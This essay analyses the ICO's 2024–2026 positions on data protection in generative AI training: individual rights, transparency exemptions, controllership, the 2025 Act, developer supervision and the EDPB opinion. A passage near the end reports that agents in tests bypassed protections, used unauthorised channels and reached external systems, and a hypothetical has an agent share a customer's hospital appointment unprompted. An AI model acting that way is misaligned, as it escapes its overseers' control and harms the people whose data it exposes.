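In its December reply on *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO said that output filters "may not be sufficient" because they do not remove data from the model. It also said that organisations need tools for every right, not only erasure. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a patient does not show the patient what data the developer holds. The filter could also affect other people, since blocking a common name would block output about everyone who shares it.

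The wording allowed that a filter might be enough in some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still treats as unresolved whether a filter can satisfy the accuracy principle if the model remains unchanged.

The ICO did not order anyone to retrain a model either. It noted that the right to erasure does not apply where a developer relying on legitimate interests has an overriding interest in continuing the processing, provided it passes the three-part test. CIPL wanted this assessment to include a model's benefits to society and its need for representative data. The exception to erasure does not cover rectification if a person can prove the data is wrong.

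Still, the ICO was "increasingly concerned" that many organisations could not respond effectively to requests, particularly about scraped data, and warned that their processing might be unlawful. It had asked for tested and verifiable methods, but neither developers nor the wider industry provided clear evidence of any. This seriously weakens the industry's case, because developers were best placed to show that filters work.

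### When developers need not tell or identify people

Article 14 of the UK GDPR covers personal data that an organisation obtains from someone other than the person concerned. The organisation must tell that person, among other things, who it is, why it is using the data and on what legal basis. Under Article 14(5)(b), as it stood in 2024, this duty did not apply if informing people was impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the aims of the processing.

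In May the ICO accepted that contacting everyone in a scraped dataset was likely to be impossible or disproportionate. But a developer using the exemption still has to protect people's rights, including by publishing:

- the sources, types and categories of personal data it used
- its purposes and lawful basis, including the specific interests it is pursuing
- prominent, accessible ways for people to exercise their rights.

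The ICO thought that describing the source only as "publicly accessible information" was too vague for people to tell whether their data was included. Some developers defended such broad categories. CIPL wanted general public notices to be enough, and argued that developers should not have to index their datasets by person just to provide information. The British Copyright Council, in *ICO consultation* (2024), thought it would be "perverse" for developers to undermine people's privacy by claiming that these duties were disproportionate. It suggested that developers keep central records to reduce the need to answer individual requests from scratch. In December the ICO kept the exemption, but warned against treating transparency as a "token gesture".

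Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, if an organisation's purposes do not require it to identify someone, it need not collect or keep extra information just to comply with the law. According to Fieldfisher's *Article 11 Processing which does not require identification*, if the organisation can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, it must tell them so if possible. Articles 15 to 20, which include the rights of access, rectification and erasure, then do not apply unless the person supplies more information.

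CIPL gave the example of trying to identify one "John Smith" among all the John Smiths online. This is a real difficulty, and Article 11 exists partly to stop organisations from building detailed records of people in case they make a request. But a John Smith might give the developer the address of his blog, which could let it find his posts in the dataset. The address would be much less help in finding any trace of the posts in the finished model.

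Technology trade bodies argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot identify whom it relates to. Article 11 does not support this, since it applies to organisations that process personal data.

The ICO narrowed the use of Article 11 in December. Developers must assess case by case whether they can identify someone, be able to demonstrate that they cannot, and offer people easy ways to provide more information. They must not apply the article so broadly that it undermines people's rights. Much of this was already in the law, but the ICO had ruled out using Article 11 as a blanket answer to every request.

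Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* took the ICO's position to mean that developers should design systems in which they can identify a specific person's data at every stage, including inside the model. This reading seems too strong. The ICO required developers to build in measures for handling requests, but it also said that Article 11 guards against keeping data unnecessarily.

### Who is responsible, and why the contract does not decide

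A right is of little use if the developer and the deployer each refer the person to the other. In the August chapter, the ICO therefore asked which of them is a controller, and for which processing.

Whether an organisation is a controller or a processor depends on whether it makes the "overarching decisions", such as what data to use, where to get it and what to use it for. A processor may choose only things like the hardware or security arrangements. The ICO looked at who has real influence, so a contract that calls a developer a processor does not make it one. Otherwise a powerful developer could make its customers responsible for a system they could neither inspect nor change.

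This risk is greatest with closed-access models. The developer's choices of training data and model design partly determine what happens to personal data once a customer uses the model. The ICO therefore thought the developer and deployer would often be joint controllers. A company that modifies an open-access model on its own computers is more likely to be a separate controller.

The ICO illustrated this with company A, which sells access to a model called Core, and company B, which wants a version adapted to its own business:

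1. A collects training data and builds Core. It also fine-tunes Core on its own data to make Core-1, which it uses in a consumer application. A is the controller throughout because it makes all the decisions.
2. B sends A its customers' data to create a new version, Core-2. B is a controller. A is most likely a processor if it acts on B's behalf and B can verify that A offers sufficient guarantees of compliance.
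3. A fine-tunes Core on B's data. If B has meaningful influence over the main decisions, A is a processor. If B lacks that influence but the two companies' purposes and means are inextricably linked, they are joint controllers.
4. A runs Core-2 on its own cloud to produce answers for B. Again, A may be a processor or a joint controller, depending on how much control B has.
5. A wants to train later versions of Core on what people type into Core-2. This is a new purpose. If A was a processor during fine-tuning, it may do this only if B agrees to transfer the data to it as a separate controller. If they were joint controllers, A is a separate controller for the new training and needs a data-sharing arrangement with B.

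The example is clearest at the last step, where A becomes responsible in its own right because it reuses the data for itself, whatever the companies' roles were during fine-tuning. Steps three and four are less helpful because the ICO did not say how much influence is "meaningful". B might choose every customer record that goes into Core-2 and still know nothing about the data used to train Core.

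In a second ICO scenario, A sells B a copy of the model Core. A "could be" a controller for the sale, depending on whether anyone could identify people from the model, so the dispute about what models contain matters here too. B then combines Core with other systems to build a public application, and is the controller for that.

### The case against joint controllership

Developers accepted that they are controllers while building a model, but most did not want that responsibility once customers use it. Technology firms and trade bodies said that developers have too little influence at that stage to be controllers and are processors instead. Some accepted that joint controllership could arise, but thought that deployers' purposes are usually entirely separate from developers'.

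CIPL's *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024) argued that joint controllership should not be the starting assumption. In its example, Developer A trains a language model on public data and licenses it to Deployer B, which fine-tunes it or builds it into products for its own purposes. CIPL concluded that the companies are controllers one after the other, even though B never saw the training data. It considered how much A tells B to be a question of transparency, and argued that B's failure to do its own compliance work cannot make A a controller.

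CIPL's example is similar to the ICO's second scenario, where B is also a controller in its own right. The real disagreement is about models that the developer continues to host. CIPL's argument is weaker for these models, because a developer that runs the system, holds the data and can change the model still has considerable control. But CIPL was right that B's lack of information does not by itself prove that A helped decide why B uses the model.

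Other objections were practical. One trade body warned that the stronger party could push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that sharing control could delay answers to access requests. A technology company preferred clear contracts. Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?* largely accepted the ICO's analysis but called for a new category of controller specifically for generative AI.

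Publishers feared becoming joint controllers by accident. The British Copyright Council's *Generative AI call for evidence* (2024) argued that a publisher cannot assess the risks to data in its care if it does not know that a developer is scraping that data. This complaint about undisclosed scraping is stronger than the fear of joint controllership, which looks overstated under the ICO's own test because a publisher with no say in the training does not jointly decide its purpose.

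The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* kept the position in December, in slightly more cautious wording. Joint controllership was "more likely" where both companies retain shared objectives or influence during deployment. The ICO said critics had misunderstood joint controllership, which does not require companies to share every task equally and lets them agree who does what. This answers the worry about duplicated work better than the worry about liability, which CIPL had also raised. The ICO repeated that no contract between the companies can override the facts.

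The ICO said that a developer processing data for its own purposes is a controller, whoever else benefits. It rejected some respondents' argument that a developer is still a processor when it uses a deployer's data to improve its own models, because the deployer benefits from the improvement. Company A therefore cannot rely on B's instructions to justify training the next version of Core, and needs a lawful basis of its own.

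## How the positions were applied to AI developers up to December 2026

In May 2024, while the consultation was still running, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in the UK and the EU that from 26 June it would train AI models on their public posts. It relied on legitimate interests as its lawful basis. People could object, but the form asked them to explain how the training affected them. The ICO and the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company to wait, and Meta paused the plan on 14 June.

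In the UK the pause lasted three months. Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with training its AI on adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions, leaving out private messages and the accounts of under-18s. It had simplified the objection form and given people longer to use it. The ICO said that it would monitor the training but had not approved it, and that Meta was responsible for demonstrating compliance. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, wanted the ICO to block the plan. Meta waited until May 2025 to start the training in the EU.

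Meta's case was fairly easy because the company knows whose accounts the posts come from and can notify those people before training starts. If they object in time, it can leave their posts out instead of having to remove them from a finished model. A developer that scrapes strangers' posts from the web can do very little of this. Even Meta has no obvious way to notify someone who has no account but appears in a friend's photo.

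An earlier case concerned My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on ChatGPT. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the ICO was concerned that Snap's impact assessments had not adequately covered the risks of targeting 13- to 17-year-olds with advertising and of processing special category data. The ICO closed the case in May 2024 after Snap revised its assessment. It did not fine either company.

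In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO took credit for changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Some of these changes stopped processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. The ICO said the changes would benefit an estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI. That estimate seems generous, because it covers AI users in general and the changes concern three companies' products. It also leaves out people who don't use AI but whose data is in the training sets.

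### How lawyers read the December 2024 response

Stephen Almond, the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, published a blog post alongside the response, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (2024). He described a "serious lack of transparency" about training data and said the replies showed that it was damaging public trust. The claim about trust was less well supported than the one about transparency, for which the evidence was good, because only 22 replies came from members of the public.

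Lawyers agreed that the ICO had become stricter about scraping, but not on how much. In *ICO Gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know*, Slaughter and May called the position on legitimate interests "more robust" and thought the submissions about licensed data had particularly influenced it. The firm also found the chapter on controllership useful for other complex supply chains. Chambers went further and concluded that using personal data to train generative AI was unlikely to pass the balancing test. That conclusion omits an important condition, because the ICO had said that developers would struggle to pass if their poor transparency kept people from exercising their rights. A more transparent developer might still pass.

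By June 2025, lawyers were calling the response valuable guidance with gaps. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* lists three grey areas: special category data, when developers and deployers become joint controllers, and how much developers must tell people whose data they got from third parties. The ICO's new strategy mentioned the use of special category data in foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many products), which the lawyers thought might mean the ICO would closely examine compliance with Article 9.

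### What the 2025 Act changed

The bill that the ICO had warned might affect its positions became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. Its key data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026).

Parliament added a seventh lawful basis, "recognised legitimate interests". An organisation using it must still show that the processing is necessary, but does not have to balance its interest against those of the people concerned. Cripps had suggested something similar for generative AI in 2024. However, Parliament limited the new basis to a list of public interests, such as national security, emergencies, preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. Training a commercial model is not on the list. Ministers can add to the list by regulations, so a government could try to exempt AI training from the balancing test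 this way. Unless that happens, developers that scrape the web must still rely on ordinary legitimate interests and meet all three parts of the test.

The Act also rewrote the rules on reusing data. An organisation now compares a new use with its own purpose for collecting the data, even if it got the data from someone else. A developer that scrapes a patient forum to train one model and later wants to train another must therefore consider whether the second model is compatible with its own reason for scraping, rather than with the patients' reasons for posting. This makes the compatibility test easier for a developer that described its original purpose broadly, though a vague purpose still causes problems under other provisions. Even if the second model is compatible, the developer still needs a lawful basis for it.

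Parliament treats reuse of data for scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which it was collected, if the organisation applies the required safeguards. Its definition of scientific research includes commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific. Some developers may argue that this covers model training, though the argument seems stronger for a laboratory publishing experiments than for a company developing a new chatbot.

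The rules on automated decisions also changed, which matters more for AI agents. The old law prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects on people, subject to exceptions. According to Bevan Brittan, the prohibition now applies only to such decisions based entirely or partly on special category data.

### The guidance that appeared and the guidance that did not

In 2025, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a joint statement on foundation models, *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services. According to RPC's *ICO and CMA release joint statement on AI foundation models*, they did not consider open-source or closed-source models inherently preferable, but each type needs its own safeguards. The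 regulators also repeated the ICO's December 2024 position on technical controls and licences. This does not solve OpenUK's problem, because a developer that publishes its weights without restrictions has neither kind of control.

Other promised documents took longer. In early 2026, two years after the February 2024 chapter on purpose limitation, the ICO was still promising new guidance on the subject, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*. Respondents had asked for examples of a specific training purpose and were still waiting for them.

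The most important missing document is a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO wrote in its *Next steps* on agentic AI that it was developing the code and would consult in 2026 on updated guidance about automated decisions. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) told the government that its priorities for 2026/27 would include the code and dedicated guidance on agents. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* also lists a guide for the public on how online AI tools use their data, and a resource to help small firms and public bodies check AI services before buying them. The code had still not appeared in November 2026, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from it.

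### Eleven developers under supervision

Without waiting for the code, the ICO set up a programme in 2025 to supervise the companies that build foundation models. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose eleven companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. The selection therefore provides little information about smaller developers, which may have less money for compliance and get less attention.

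The eleven were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Stability AI and Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The investigation was still under way in October 2026.

Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, described two formal investigations, one into X.AI LLC and one into X Internet Unlimited Company, the company behind the social network X. Both concern the use of personal data in relation to Grok and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. Supervision depends on a company's cooperation, while a formal investigation can end in an enforcement notice or a fine, so it makes sense that the ICO did not run both processes at once. As a result, the developer facing the most serious action is the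 only one of the eleven without published commitments.

### Changes made and changes promised

On 8 October 2026 the ICO, by then legally the Information Commission, published a report on this work, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. It announced that all ten remaining companies had "made, or committed to make" changes. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) described the changes as clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

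Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives examples of a change already made and one promised. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for people who do not use its products, to explain its separate purposes for using personal data at different stages of a model's development. Apple has said it will update its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment, the document in which an organisation works through the three-part test. The new versions are to cover Apple's purposes for processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters.

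Anthropic's change closely follows the February 2024 chapter, in which the ICO wanted developers to separate their purposes and explain them to people whose information is in the training data. It is an improvement for anyone who reads the policy, but a person who has never used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has little reason to look for it. Apple's promise is harder for outsiders to check because companies usually keep these assessments internal. The ICO can ask to see them, and it said it was monitoring whether the developers keep their commitments.

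Both examples are also changes to documents, and neither removes anything from an existing model. A better privacy policy helps people find out that a developer may hold their data, and a better assessment might persuade a developer to filter out more of that data.

### What the ICO now expects, and what it concedes

Poireault lists four expectations that the ICO set for developers that train models on personal data:

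- identify a lawful basis
- provide meaningful transparency
- enable people to exercise their rights
- show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

The first three restate the law. The fourth is harder to meet than it looks, because the ICO found in 2024 that developers could offer hardly any verifiable evidence that their safeguards worked. A developer would need something like test results showing how often the model reveals personal data with and without a filter, not just a description of the filter.

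The ICO also took positions on two matters that its 2024 response had left unsettled: how developers can lawfully use special category data, and whether foundation models may contain personal data. On the second, new evidence had further weakened the claim some developers made in 2024 that models store no data. The ICO pointed to a growing number of reports that people can extract training data from models. According to Poireault, it noted that this data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (secret codes that let software log in to a service).

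In the report, the ICO acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for complying with data protection law and with the duty to design systems around data protection from the start. It said it was "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government". Heaton (2026) pointed out in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that one unsolved problem is how to remove someone's details from a model that has already learned from them.

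In 2023 the ICO told developers that the technology was novel but the principles were unchanged. It still has not said that the principles should change, and its reference to "technical challenges" falls well short of calling the training unlawful. Its decision to involve ministers suggests that it does not expect better engineering to solve the problem soon, although it did say that it expects privacy technology to keep maturing. Its wording leaves open whether the government should fund research, clarify the law or relax it, and these options would affect the people whose data is used very differently.

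*Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, calls existing privacy frameworks, including the EU's GDPR, "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models. It also warns that the public largely depends on developers to protect its privacy voluntarily. The paper is not about the ICO's programme, and "fundamentally" may be too strong, since a developer could train on licensed or carefully filtered data. But if the conflict lies in the training method, a programme that relies on commitments has a weakness, because ten companies can keep every promise they made and still not comply fully.

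The ICO described its approach as pragmatic and proportionate, and said it would intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or lack adequate safeguards. One argument for this approach is that ordering ten companies to withdraw their models would probably have led to long court battles with uncertain outcomes, while two years of scrutiny did produce some changes. The drawback is that nobody outside the ICO knows which of the ten, if any, passed the legitimate interests test.

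### The European Data Protection Board's answers

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, was working on the same problems. It adopted *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, which the Irish regulator had requested, on 17 December 2024, five days after the ICO's response.

The ICO and the EDPB both accept that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for training, and both apply a three-part test. Neither assumes that people expect their data to be used to train a model just because it is publicly available. The EDPB suggested safeguards including an unconditional right to opt out and a delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. Meta's revised UK plan had moved in a similar direction.

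The EDPB was more definite than the ICO about whether a model contains personal data. A developer that trained a model on personal data can treat it as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting that data from the model or obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, and the developer should keep documents that prove this. In December 2024 the ICO had said only that people's rights extend to a model "if a model contains personal data", without saying how small the risk must be for a developer to claim that it does not. The EDPB's test is stricter, but developers can apply it more easily because they know what to measure.

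The EDPB also considered models that developers had trained unlawfully. It said that regulators may impose corrective measures, which could include erasing the dataset or the model, and that a company deploying someone else's model should appropriately check how the developer built it. The ICO's consultation had no separate chapter on this problem.

The opinion left out special category data, which the EDPB took up in draft guidelines on web scraping in 2026. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, compared the UK and EU positions and called the subject "a known problem without a solution", because no Article 9 condition fits model development neatly, while broad scraping is likely to pick up some sensitive data. The EDPB accepts that even with filters, developers cannot always tell beforehand whether they will collect any. It proposed that incidental, residual collection may fall outside the strict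 prohibition, case by case, under four conditions:

- the processing resembles the activity of a search engine
- the developer did not intend to collect sensitive data
- it was genuinely difficult to determine beforehand whether the scraping would capture such data
- the developer takes measures to prevent its dissemination.

The EDPB based this exception on *GC and Others*, a judgment of the EU's top court about search engines. The first condition is awkward because the ICO had warned in 2024 that the reasoning in search-engine cases may not apply to generative AI. If the ICO was right, few developers could use the exception. The fourth is difficult for anyone who publishes a model's weights and cannot control what others extract from them. Jameson nonetheless found the UK and EU positions broadly aligned, with differences in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of special category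 data.

In September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, an account of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025. The report includes the five data protection issues the Commission raised most often in its recommendations, and advice on common documentation failures.

### AI agents and the 2024 chapter on responsibility

On the day it published the developers' commitments, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents. The call closed on 20 November 2026. The ICO plans to use the replies in its guidance on agents and in the statutory code.

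The ICO had also contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. DIGIT reported that in some cases agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

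In its January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO wrote that agents share many of the issues in the consultation series, and that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It listed the division between controllers and processors among the new risks. Much of this is based on the consultation's August 2024 chapter, which already counted plug-ins as part of the supply chain.

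Heaton advised businesses that responsibility for an agent lies with them and "for the most part" not with the company that built it. This is a sensible warning to small firms, but it is simpler than the ICO's position in 2024, when it thought that the developer and deployer of a closed-access model would often be joint controllers. The developer's choices arguably matter even more for an agent, because they affect which data it looks for as well as what it writes.

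Suppose a travel company uses a hosted agent to rebook customers after cancellations. The agent searches a customer's inbox for the booking, finds a hospital letter, and gives the appointment time to a hotel to justify an early check-in. The travel company is a controller because it chose the purpose. The developer may be a joint controller because it hosts the agent and trained it to search widely. The hotel is a controller for whatever it does with the information. But the letter is special category data, nobody told the agent to use it, and someone needs an Article 9 condition for that use. The 2024 test identifies who made the overarching decisions, so it is much less help with a decision the agent made partway through the task.
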